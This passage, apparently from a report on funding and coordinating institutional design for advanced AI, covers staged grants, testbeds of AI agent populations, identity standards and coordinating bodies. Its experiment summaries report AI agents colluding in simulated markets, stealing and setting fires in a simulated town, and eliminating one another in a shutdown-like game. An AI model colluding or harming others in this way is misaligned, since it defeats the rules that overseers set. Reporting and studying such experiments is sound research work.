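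This method needs neither a buyer nor a test, so its first half, choosing the problems, transfers easily. A funder could ask judges, city officials and people who have lost a benefit through a failed identity check to help choose. Like patients in the cancer programme, they would bring up difficulties that researchers don't have. Choosing between pilot projects is harder because a constitution has no early test comparable to showing that a drug shrinks tumours in mice. A funder should also leave some money outside the agreed priorities, because a process that looks for consensus tends to drop problems that only a few people take seriously.

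ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, funds several competing solutions, then gives more to the ones that do well and stops funding the rest. It also has a team that introduces projects to private investors. Those investors have added $14.6 billion to $4.2 billion of public money, about $3.50 for each public dollar. Some would have invested anyway, so the agency did not cause all of this investment.

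Staged money is only as good as the test between the stages. Suppose a funder has $2 million and eight designs to choose from, two of which are sound. Taking a design to completion costs $500,000, of which the first $100,000 pays for a trial. The funder can complete four designs chosen at random, or try all eight and continue with three:

| Way of spending $2 million | Sound designs completed if the trial is always right | Sound designs completed if the trial is no better than chance |
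|---|---|---|
| Complete four chosen at random | 1 | 1 |
| Try eight, continue with three | 2 | 0.75 |

Staging breaks even if one in three of the designs it keeps is sound, compared with one in four overall, so the test for choosing them has to be only somewhat better than chance. It is enough for designers to agree on a few things that make a court for AI agents bad, such as an operator being able to escape a fine by renaming the agent, even if they disagree about what makes one good. The main danger is a test that rewards the wrong quality. If the funder keeps the three best-written papers, and the weaker designs have the better writers, staging will do worse than chance.

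When funders don't use a test, they more commonly look at inputs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. These conditions are easy to check, and they protect the funder against paying for staff who never arrive. But they don't measure the quality of the research, and a design project that met such targets could grow quickly without producing an institution that works.

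Institutions in the network of Wellcome Leap, a funder of health research, use a single master funding agreement. A university that wins five grants under a master agreement negotiates the main terms once instead of five times. The agreement also gives Wellcome Leap quick access to 1.5 million scientists, though it funds only some of them. This approach would transfer almost completely to programmes in this field. The Alignment Project similarly uses a standard agreement that grantees can't negotiate, although its other funders may use their own terms.

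Many design projects are too small to have a contracts office, so they would save less time than a university would. They would gain more from the same rules about ownership and publication in every grant. If all funders required the same open licence, Team B could build Team A's credential into its assembly without asking a lawyer, even if the teams had not met when they signed their grants.

The last model is the advance market commitment, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet instead of giving a grant to develop it. Suppose a foundation promises $5 for each of the first million people who use a credential that meets its conditions. A team that can build one for $2 million, with a 50% chance of success, can expect $2.5 million in return, so the attempt is worth making. If every team fails, the foundation pays nothing. Teams also have a reason to make their designs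 compatible if the foundation makes this a condition.

Weyl and colleagues suggest such commitments for credentials that work across systems and for computation that protects privacy. They cite Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. But Warp Speed also spread $18 billion over eight vaccine candidates and had the army oversee factory construction, so its success is evidence for the whole package more than for guaranteed demand.

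Weyl and colleagues chose their examples well, because a credential can have users, a price and a measurable error rate. The Global Deliberation Coordinator also planned to use an advance market commitment. A company or international body could promise to pay for a certain number of deliberations, but it would be harder to specify in advance what counts as a good one. A treaty organisation or a constitution for AI agents has no market to guarantee and no specification to meet. Even where the model fits, small teams have to find the $2 million before anyone pays them.

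### What links cost in money and time

Studies of scientific funding suggest what a funder would have to pay for these links, though none of them covers institutional design.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond when a funder offers money for particular topics. Getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. But more productive scientists seemed to go after these grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

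A shared problem statement will therefore mostly attract people who already work on something close to it, unless the grants are large. At $200,000 a year including overheads, $15,000 pays for about four weeks of a researcher's time. The Future of Life Institute's winners included people from the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who hardly had to change direction. The Alignment Project wanted newcomers from other disciplines, and its much larger grants were more likely to attract them.

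Joint work also starts slowly. *Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compared large tobacco research centres that combined several disciplines with ordinary grants to individual investigators in the same field. The grants began between 1994 and 2004, and the researchers followed their publications for up to ten years. The centres published less at first, then overtook the individual grants and had higher publication rates overall. Their papers had more authors but appeared in journals of similar standing. Their output was also more consistent than that of the individual grants, which varied enormously.

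The comparison was not randomised, so the teams that won large centre grants may have been stronger to begin with. Still, a slow start is to be expected when an economist and a lawyer have to learn each other's vocabulary. The Alignment Project expected most grants to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. If links among design teams take as long to produce results as those in the tobacco centres did, a funder who evaluates them after a year may abandon them just before they become useful.

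A grant that spreads a project over many institutions can also make it worse. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination Costs and Project Outcomes in Multi-University Collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities reported fewer results. They also did less to coordinate their work, although they presumably needed to do more, and this shortfall statistically explained the lower number of results. The data can't rule out that these projects were attempting harder work.

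If the explanation is right, a funder shouldn't reward applicants for adding partners to a proposal, and should pay for coordination separately so that it doesn't cut into teams' research time. At the same $200,000 a year, it would cost about $230,000 to give each of 60 grantees one week to try out another grantee's design and write down where it clashed with their own. That is less than 1% of the budget of a programme the size of the Alignment Project.

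## Shared experiments and compatible technical standards

Projects can also be linked by a shared experimental setting, called a testbed, or an agreed technical format, called a standard, even if no funder asks for it and the teams never agree on a plan. Teams that test their designs on the same simulated population can compare results, and teams that use the same format for proving identity can connect their designs without having met.

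### Matched populations of AI agents

A rule's effect on a human society is hard to isolate because countries with different rules also differ in their people, wealth and history. Törnberg proposes testing rules on AI agents instead. A researcher would create several populations of agents from the same models, give them the same tasks and computing power, and place each population under different rules. A consistent difference in outcomes would then come from the rules.

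Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. One population of research agents might have to review other papers before submitting its own, while another could choose whether to review. Testing rules in combination would show whether two good rules undermine each other. Törnberg would measure capability and alignment separately, since the same rules could improve one and worsen the other. Capability includes whether reviewers catch errors that researchers have planted in manuscripts, and alignment includes whether agents avoid unauthorised coordination.

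MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, puts such rules into software. Agents' operators must contribute reviews if they want to publish, and reviewers judge a paper's soundness separately from its importance. The rules are in a machine-readable file, and a public log records activities and decisions. In principle, a researcher could change one rule, run the journal again and compare the logs.

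Nobody appears to have done this yet. Törnberg reports no experimental results, so his seven design principles, five of which MoltJournal implements, are still hypotheses. He admits, for instance, that compulsory reviewing could produce superficial reviews or collusion. But other researchers have tested the programme's premise that the same agents behave differently under different rules.

### Experiments that change only the rules

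Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, created a market with four AI buyers and four AI sellers, who could each trade one unit per round. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result is three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept all this fixed and varied only the trading rules, over 1,000 rounds in total. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved:

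| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, matched by a program | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Open offers, made one at a time | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Random pairs bargain | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

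Sealed offers did best on average, probably because the program did most of the matching between buyers and sellers. But Claude did better with open offers, while Gemini did worst with them. A designer who tested only one model could easily choose the wrong rule for another.

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, found the same problem in a game about shared losses. Three agents must put enough of their resources into a common fund to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Elimination stands in for something like a shutdown. Chen tried five rules on seven models in 33,924 games. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, whose groups lost 9% of their agents. The same rule was the most dangerous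 for four other models, and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents lost 58%.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its effect. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, groups eliminated the poorest agent 81% of the time when the rule said this would happen, but 22% of the time when the rule worked the same way without saying so. Over three rounds, agents could work out the hidden rule from the results, and the 22% rose to 65%. Hiding how a rule works will therefore probably not keep an institution safe for long.

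Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether penalties work on AI agents. In the simulated markets of *Institutional AI*, with 90 runs for each set of rules, agents colluded severely in 50% of runs without governance and in 5.6% of runs with enforced sanctions. A written ban without enforcement made no reliable difference. But Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents who received them. They ran a simulated town 79 times with Grok agents who could steal, fight and set fire to buildings. In one of their studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

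That finding mostly reflects one agent, whose prompt encouraged it to offend and which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that study. The firms in the simulated markets were trying to make money, so a fine gave them a reason to stop. The deterrence condition in *Institutional AI*, that the expected penalty must exceed the gain, works only on agents that weigh the two. For agents that don't, blocking the action is safer. When software in the town blocked criminal actions before they took effect, it stopped all 341 attempts in 18 runs, though the design almost guarantees this result.

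Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found that runs with identical rules could turn out very differently. Researchers who run each set of rules only once may therefore mistake chance for the effect of a rule.

### Institutions with no human precedent

Most of these experiments use familiar institutions, such as markets and fines. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) points out that human institutions assume participants who can't be copied and who each persist as one person. It proposes describing every institution with a common checklist of questions, such as who holds which position, who owes what to whom, who knows what, and how people settle payments. Sealed-bid and open auctions, for example, share a rule for who wins but differ in what bidders know. Researchers can then look for new institutions among the combinations that match no known one. The checklist is meant to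 change whenever AI agents reveal a distinction it can't express, unlike Ruan's sixteen cells, which come from a theory of what every society needs.

Gurney and Morstatter illustrate this with sixteen AI suppliers whose planning skill gets copied. Each copy can count as a new supplier that earns its own money, a licensed tool whose owner gets paid, or a successor that shares the original's duties, so that either can fulfil a contract for both. In a simulation, the agents completed the same 64 tasks in exactly the same way however the copies were counted, but the economy had 40 participants when copies were suppliers or successors and 24 when they were tools.

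Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it could not show what happens when a copy breaks a contract. Team C, the imaginary team that writes rules for contracts between AI agents, would need to know this. The team could add failures to the same simulation and see who ends up paying under each arrangement, without building a new testbed.

Agents can also design rules themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery where agents write laws as short computer programs. Software checks each proposal, and the agents vote on the valid ones.

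In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) ran a much larger experiment, a "city" of about 10,000 research agents in which labs compete for grants of computing power. One lab reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing power, though the other labs in the city that tested the idea did not all agree. It is unclear how much the city's institutions contributed, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the city with a less organised population with the same computing power, as Törnberg's programme calls for.

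### From agents to people

These results apply most directly to institutions for AI agents. They are weaker evidence about people, who can't be copied and are less likely to all make the same mistakes than agents that run on one model.

People and language models also respond differently to incentives. In a standard experiment, four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. When people can pay to punish each other, contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this experiment with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, and punishment lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some of the models tended to punish the most generous players. These are fairly small, old models from one family, so stronger ones may behave differently.

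Agents may reach the same result as people for different reasons. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Agents running on Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. But people used about five punishments for every three rewards, while the Llama agents used about one punishment for every seventeen rewards. A designer who looked only at contributions might remove the punishments, which the agents hardly needed but people may have needed.

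Comparisons between auction rules seem to transfer from models to people better than exact numbers do. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with published auction experiments. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, whereas most models that make mistakes bid less. But GPT-4o tended to make larger errors in the auction formats where people do. When five formats were ranked by difficulty for GPT-4o and for people, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.60, which means they agreed on eight of the ten pairs.

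GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, bid almost perfectly, so its results did not show where people make mistakes. More capable models may therefore be worse stand-ins for people, at least without special training to imitate them.

Testbeds are still worth having, partly because they are cheap. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400. Failures in a testbed are also more informative than successes. If a simulated resident can vote twice in Team B's citizens' assembly, real residents can too, but a simulation without problems proves little about how people would behave. If Team B tested its assembly with Team A's credential, it would immediately notice the missing residence check.

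### Designs tuned to the test

When many teams use the same testbed, some will learn to do well on the test without producing better institutions. This can happen even if nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose 20 designs are equally good, and luck typically moves a design's score by five points. The highest scorer will then look about nine points better than it is. Rerunning the test would reveal this.

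Fresh runs would not help if the design suits only the models in the test. A team that used Chen's game to find the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro would have picked the worst rule for four of the other six models. Testbed organisers should therefore keep some models and scenarios secret until the final test, and replace them regularly.

A testbed can also leave out the behaviour that matters. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no existing system is a full agent society, which would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy and a large population. Rules that are too strict suppress the behaviour researchers want to study, and if the system is too complex, nobody can tell what caused what. Chen's three agents can't show how a rumour spreads through a crowd, while Asaria's 10,000 make it hard to isolate the effect of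 one rule. Design projects would learn more from a small testbed and a large one than from a single medium-sized one, and they would be less likely to all miss the same things.

### One identity format for three teams

The simulated town also shows how organisations can work together without trusting each other. In one study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the central server. When that organisation cheated, the server let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. Neither happened in ten runs where each organisation checked a shared record for itself. The organisations had to agree only on the format of the record and the rules for checking it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the system they tested, and the agents could not attack it, so a real system would face harder conditions.

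An agreed boundary of this kind is called an interface. Each team can change anything on its own side as long as what crosses the boundary keeps the same form. For the three imaginary teams, the interface could be a signed digital statement about a person or an agent. The holder shows a service only the parts of the statement that the service needs, and the service checks the signature.

- **Team A** signs a statement that the holder is human.
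- **Team B** asks for that statement and for one from the city that the holder lives there. It also needs a code that the holder's software calculates from a secret and the name of the assembly. The same person always gets the same code for one assembly, so nobody can take two seats. The codes for different assemblies don't match, so nobody can use them to track people.
- **Team C** asks for the name of the person or company responsible for an agent, encrypted so that only a court can read it.

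If a resident sends an agent to the assembly, the agent uses the resident's code and takes the resident's only seat. The format leaves Team B to decide whether the assembly should admit agents. It also creates a new risk, because anyone who steals the court's key can read all the names.

A common format saves more work as the number of projects grows. Connecting five kinds of credential directly to eight services takes 40 connections, but only 13 if each credential and service connects to the same format. A common format also means that teams no longer have to arrive at the same convention by chance.

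### Existing standards for identity and agents

Much of this format already exists. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard for Verifiable Credentials, which are signed statements of this kind. Another W3C standard, for Decentralized Identifiers, lets people carry a digital identity from one provider to another. According to Weyl and colleagues, it is the basis for pilot programmes for educational credentials and healthcare in Europe. An industry coalition has a standard for signed records of how someone made or edited a piece of content.

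AI agents have communication standards too. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools and data. In 2025, Google released Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies find each other and pass on tasks. Each agent using Agent2Agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and can name the organisation that provides the agent. But naming an organisation doesn't make it legally responsible for what the agent does, so Team C would still need an agreed statement of responsibility that courts accept.

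### From a proposal to an internet standard

The internet's Request for Comments (RFC) process is a useful precedent for agreeing on such a statement. It began in 1969 as a series of informal notes among researchers building the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, now uses it to set standards in roughly these steps:

1. Anyone can post a draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates it.
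2. If enough people are interested, a working group adopts the draft and revises it on a public mailing list.
3. The group's chairs look for "rough consensus". They don't count votes, but judge whether the group has properly dealt with the objections.
4. The whole IETF gets a last chance to comment, and a steering group decides whether to approve the draft.
5. The approved text becomes a numbered RFC with the status of a proposed standard. Its content never changes after that, and corrections to the standard need a new RFC.
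6. It can become a full Internet Standard once it is in wide use and at least two independently built versions work together.

Adopting the standards is voluntary, and companies do it because they want their products to work with everyone else's. Many proposed standards are widely used without ever reaching the last step of the process. Weyl and colleagues cite this process as evidence that open cooperation between organisations can govern shared infrastructure on a large scale.

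The standards process suits some parts of institutional design better than others. Engineers can quickly check whether two programs can read the same credential, but no comparable test shows whether a citizens' assembly is fair. Designers would also have to seek out people who would lose a pension if an identity check failed, because those people are unlikely to follow a technical mailing list.

### Standards fixed too early

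Mistakes in early standards can last for decades. The email standard of 1982 let senders put any return address on a message, which was a minor problem when few people used the network. By the time fraud and spam were widespread, mail servers everywhere depended on the standard, so engineers had to add identity checks on top of it. A standard that lets AI agents name any operator without proof would create the same problem.

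Shared standards are most dangerous when everyone has to switch at once or when people can't replace what the standard relies on. India's Aadhaar system, for example, holds biometric data on more than 1.3 billion people, who can't change their fingerprints if that data is stolen. For standards that record where content came from, Weyl and colleagues recommend revising the requirements as people use them instead of fixing arbitrary ones too soon.

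But waiting is also risky. Weyl and colleagues warn that without shared standards, agents will cooperate only inside "walled gardens", where the existing platforms capture most of the value. The three teams could limit both risks by agreeing early on how to sign and check a statement, which the W3C standards largely cover already. They could define a responsible operator in a separate document with a version number and an expiry date, and revise it after a few contracts have gone wrong.

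## What a coordinating body needs to work

An expiry date on a shared document helps only if somebody notices when it passes, collects complaints about the old version and gets the teams to agree on a new one. A coordinating body is an organisation whose job is to do this kind of work. The president of UIDP, an organisation that helps universities and companies do research together, argues in *Collaborating to Tackle Grand Challenges* (Issues in Science and Technology) that a shared purpose rarely produces coordination by itself. Partners also need clear roles, agreed rules on intellectual property and risk, open decision-making and reliable ways to exchange information. Otherwise they tend to go back to working separately, especially when leaders change or money gets tight. Since UIDP exists to support such partnerships, one would expect its president to hold this view.

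A body that links design projects would need a mandate, decision rights, staff, information from its members, money, neutrality and a rule for closing down. How much of each it needs depends on its form.

### Secretariat, coalition or directed programme

| | Light secretariat | Membership coalition | Directed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Keeps a database, arranges meetings and joint tests | Agrees on common goals and acts on them together | Sets a target and pays teams to reach it |
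| Who decides | Each project, for itself | The members or a steering committee | A director |
| Power over a member that ignores it | None | Can publicise broken promises or expel the member | Can stop paying |
| Suits projects that | Mainly need to know about each other | Need to speak or act together | Share a target that someone can test |
| Likely failure | Members stop answering its emails | Members agree only on vague goals | Every team repeats the director's mistake |

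A secretariat could tell the three imaginary teams that their ideas about identity clash, and pay for them to spend a day on the problem. A coalition could ask them to commit publicly to one format. A programme director could choose the format and pay only the teams that use it. That would be quickest, but if the format turned out to be bad, all three designs would fail together.

### Coalitions launched in 2026

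Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September. The coalition has members on four continents, including Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Atlantic Council. Its five workstreams are coordinating policy; designing safe, open and fair AI systems; helping countries other than the United States and China work together; developing campaign messages; and creating demand for better AI products. It has two executives and a steering committee. No workstream appears to have published results, but this is weak evidence of failure less than three months after the launch.

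Six days later, the Gates Foundation and 59 other organisations announced a coalition with a more specific aim. They want 3.4 billion people whose languages AI models handle poorly to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). They plan to build open language data, track progress with benchmarks, turn the data into working tools, and protect people's privacy and consent.

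Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that this coalition will have a secretariat to track what each signatory has promised, and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps. The tracking will be difficult unless the promises become more precise, because the joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, gives no amounts for individual members. The partners have allowed a year to work out their structure and governance. One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), commented that scale matters only if the members follow through. It wants AI developers, for instance, to test their systems on less common languages.

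So far, the language coalition has delivered a goal and a list of partners. Some partners were already doing relevant work. Google, for example, has been funding a project to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across India. The secretariat shouldn't count such work as a result of the coalition unless the coalition changes it, perhaps by getting other developers to use the recordings.

The 23-member coalition behind the reverse-alignment agenda has published an essay setting out twelve challenges, and RadicalxChange followed it with an online event. Weyl and colleagues also propose ways for organisations with different interests to work together. One is secondment, in which technologists spend time working in government, civil servants in research labs, and public-interest advocates in platform companies. The United States has exchanged experts between government and research institutions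 this way for decades. Another is "patient capital", money from funders willing to wait a long time for results. The coalition has not announced any secondments or funds of its own.

Weyl and colleagues warn that experts who commit themselves to promoting a vision may stop learning from what goes wrong. They are writing about the "smart cities" coalitions, which planned to improve urban life with digital infrastructure, but the warning also applies to their own reverse-alignment coalition, which already has a preferred solution to most of its challenges. The coalition could reduce this risk by running a trial on one challenge in one city, and by writing down beforehand what result would change its mind.

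### Three layers of coordination

In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Martin Ho, Pramod Khargonekar and Eoin O'Sullivan divide research coordination into three layers. At the top, political leaders and others set broad goals such as ending cancer. At the bottom, researchers and engineers make particular advances. In the middle, agencies, companies and foundations turn a broad goal into problems small enough for a team to solve, then provide money and equipment.

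Each layer depends on the others. Without capable researchers, a goal leads only to talk. Good research without support often stops at the prototype, and the organisations in the middle waste money if they lose touch with the layer above or below them. Information therefore has to flow both ways. The essay's cases are mostly successes, and it compares none of them with similar efforts that lacked this structure, so it is better as a description of what a coordinator does than as proof that coordination works.

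The new coalitions in institutional design for advanced AI have plenty of broad goals, and there are teams working on individual projects. But few organisations turn a goal such as "democracy should keep up with AI" into a specific problem, such as how a resident's AI agent can prove where the resident lives. A coordinating body would do the most good by defining such problems, because the teams can't easily tell from a broad goal which of their assumptions have to match.

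Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme, connected all three layers. Its leaders were Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccines at the drug company GSK, and Gustave Perna, an army general. They chose eight vaccine candidates from more than a hundred and overlapped stages of development that companies normally run one after another. The first vaccines were ready in less than a year, though development often takes a decade.

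Backing eight candidates made sense because any one of them could have failed. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, there was a 94% chance that at least one would succeed. Several candidates used similar methods, so their chances were not fully independent, but backing eight still made a success more likely than backing one.

The case for backing several vaccine candidates at once holds only because a trial could show which ones worked. Researchers could count infections among people who received a vaccine and people who received a placebo. A funder could back eight constitutions for a society of AI agents and still not know which one had worked. Most institutional design lacks a clear target of this kind, so it is unsuitable for a directed programme, though a credential with maximum error rates might qualify. The language coalition is also better placed, because testers can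 detect mistranslations and count how often they happen. Pollard gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her waters have broken, and an AI system that translates this as saying she has thrown away water.

Warp Speed also relied on research that began before anyone had set its target. From 2012 to 2020, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported new kinds of vaccine. It gave Moderna $700,000 at first and later $24.6 million for clinical studies. Institutional design is probably closer to that earlier stage, when a director choosing which projects would succeed would have been guessing.

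### Mandate and decision rights

A mandate is a written statement of what the body is for. Members can leave when they stop agreeing about that purpose, as some did at SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe how 14 companies founded it in 1987 to improve how they made chips. The government paid just under half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. At first, much of its work consisted of buying equipment and experimenting with it. By 1991 it was putting about $130 million a year into projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose.

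The change may have been good, since chip makers need capable suppliers and 11 members stayed. But a body without a clear mandate will have this argument repeatedly. The mandate should state the body's purpose, who can change it, and how a member can leave. SEMATECH's members had to give two years' notice, which gave the consortium time to adjust its plans.

Decision rights specify who makes the final decision on each matter. Suppose Team A wants to remove the residence field from the common credential because it worries about surveillance, but Team B's citizens' assembly needs that field. If nobody has the right to decide, the old format officially remains in place while Team A stops using it without telling the others. If the coordinator decides alone, one team may have to rebuild its design because of a decision by someone who has never worked on it. A sensible division would let each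 team control its own design and let all the teams that use the format decide jointly on changes to it. The coordinator would control only the database and the meeting agenda.

### Staff and information from members

A coordinator has to understand several disciplines well enough to notice, for example, that a lawyer and a programmer mean different things by "identity". Without one, the body can still organize meetings and send newsletters, but it will miss the clashes it was set up to find. Ho, Khargonekar and O'Sullivan make a similar point about the leaders of Warp Speed, who between them knew research and large-scale operations.

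About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for between 6 and 30 months. Some executives said that its technology spread most easily through personal contact and that sending people had been useful. But smaller companies said they could not spare their best engineers for so long. Design projects are smaller still, and a three-person team that lent someone for six months would lose a sixth of its year's work. A week spent testing another team's design is more realistic.

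Each project could also name one person to deal with the coordinator. Taiwan's government has a similar arrangement, in which a network of trained civil servants in the ministries stays in touch with citizens while officials design and carry out policy.

A coordinator needs members to share their unpublished plans and failures. Without that information, its database would be slightly less useful than a search engine. Teams that compete for grants may be reluctant to share it, so the coordinator could keep their plans confidential. If two teams' work overlaps, the coordinator could tell them only that it does, and reveal more if both agree.

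Competing companies have managed to share more than this. China's roughly 40 Manufacturing Innovation Centers, each with 10 to 20 part-owners, require competitors to exchange knowledge but let them keep their intellectual property. SEMATECH at first tried to reward membership by making equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any product developed with its help. Equipment makers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in 1991. A secretariat meant to make designs compatible has even less reason for such a rule, since it would want outsiders to adopt the common format.

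### Money, neutrality and closing down

A body without secure money spends its time fundraising, and its best staff leave when a grant is about to end. Membership fees are one solution, but they can keep small projects out. SEMATECH, for example, charged 1% of a company's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Fees also run into the public-good problem, because a project can use a public database without paying. One or more funders could pay instead, directly or through a pooled fund, but they would then have more influence over the body than its members do.

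A neutral coordinating body has no stake in which design succeeds. Members who doubt its neutrality will be careful about what they show it. The Meaning Alignment Institute both coordinates other researchers and develops its own designs. If it ran the secretariat, a team with a rival design for AI market intermediaries might hesitate to send it an early draft. If the secretariat sits inside the Gates Foundation, it will have to judge whether the foundation has kept its own promises, and grantees may not want to admit to a funder that they have broken theirs.

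The same organisation would find it hard to run both a good campaign and a trusted secretariat, because a campaigning coalition has good reasons not to be neutral. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, presents itself as humanity's answer to the lobbyists of "Big AI". That may attract supporters, but a team that works with an AI company, or one that expects AI to change society slowly, may prefer to share its unfinished plans with someone else.

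A body with no rule for closing down can continue for years because its staff need jobs and no member wants to be the one to end it. SEMATECH reportedly had an unwritten agreement with the government that subsidies would stop after ten years if it succeeded, and in 1994 it announced that it would give them up by the 1997 fiscal year. MacAskill has suggested that a new institution should lapse unless its members renew it, and the same rule would work for a secretariat.

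The secretariat's closing date should not come too soon, since the tobacco research centres that combined several disciplines started slowly. The secretariat could check after three years whether projects are using its services, and close after five unless most projects vote to keep it. The closure rule should also specify who will maintain the database afterwards.

### An illustrative budget for 40 projects

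The figures below are assumptions for a secretariat that serves 40 projects. They use the same cost for a full-time employee as the earlier examples, $200,000 a year including overheads.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| One full-time coordinator | $200,000 |
| A half-time editor for the database of designs and their assumptions | $100,000 |
| A two-day meeting, at $1,500 for each of 40 people | $60,000 |
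| Ten week-long tests of one team's design by another, at $4,000 each | $40,000 |
| Software, accounting and legal advice | $40,000 |
| Fees for five outside board members | $20,000 |
| Savings to pay for closing down | $20,000 |
| Secretariat's budget | $480,000 |
| Members' time, at 30 hours per project and $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| Total cost | $600,000 |

The 30 hours cover an hour of updates each month, two days at the meeting, and two hours for votes and surveys. The secretariat breaks even if the average project gains $15,000 a year, the value of nearly four weeks of one researcher's work. A funder who counted only the secretariat's own budget would put the figure at $12,000, leaving out the fifth of the cost that comes from the projects' time.

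The gains will vary in size. If the secretariat only prevents duplicated work, and each success saves three months of a researcher's time, worth $50,000, it needs 12 successes a year to cover its costs. That seems like a lot for 40 projects, so it probably also needs to prevent some expensive clashes between designs.

Size matters too. About $420,000 of the cost stays the same however many projects take part, and each project adds about $4,500. With *N* projects, the gain each one needs is therefore

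$420,000 / *N* + $4,500

which comes to $25,500 for 20 projects and $9,750 for 80, although one coordinator would struggle to follow 80. Shallow Review's estimate of 5 to 10 full-time staff covers only part of the field, but it suggests that finding even 40 active projects could be difficult. Starting with a part-time coordinator and a database would be safer than hiring for a field that may not exist yet.

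### Evidence from research consortia

Nobody has measured what design projects gain from a secretariat. The closest quantitative evidence comes from companies that did research together. Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it got them to spend more on research that also benefited their rivals. The "sharing" hypothesis is that it let them spend less, by splitting the cost of experiments that each would otherwise have paid for alone.

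In data from 71 chip companies between 1970 and 1993, members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year compared with non-members, which supports the sharing hypothesis. The estimate allows for lasting differences between companies, general trends and companies' ages.

In Irwin and Klenow's model, a company's effective research is its own research plus the part of the shared research that it can use. Members contributed about $100 million a year, so if all 14 were alike, the $300 million would imply that they cut their own research by $400 million, or nearly $29 million each. Since the shared programme spent $200 million, each shared dollar would have replaced only about 14 cents of research at any one company, but $2 across all of them. A secretariat could be worth its cost in the same way, by being slightly useful to many projects.

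The estimate is uncertain because only 6 of the 14 members were in the data and the companies chose whether to join. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment from the US National Academies, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Lower spending would also be bad if the companies were simply doing less research. The results for productivity and profits were much less informative. Irwin and Klenow also asked the 14 members directly, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

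If sharing is the right explanation, companies had a reason to pay for SEMATECH without a subsidy. A minimum contribution still had to be required, because each company would have preferred that the others pay. Grant-funded projects are in a weaker position, because a team may not be allowed to spend its grant on membership fees.

Studies of many consortia can show which ones do better. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the joint work. Where possible, they compared members with similar companies that had stayed out, because companies that are good at research are more likely to join.

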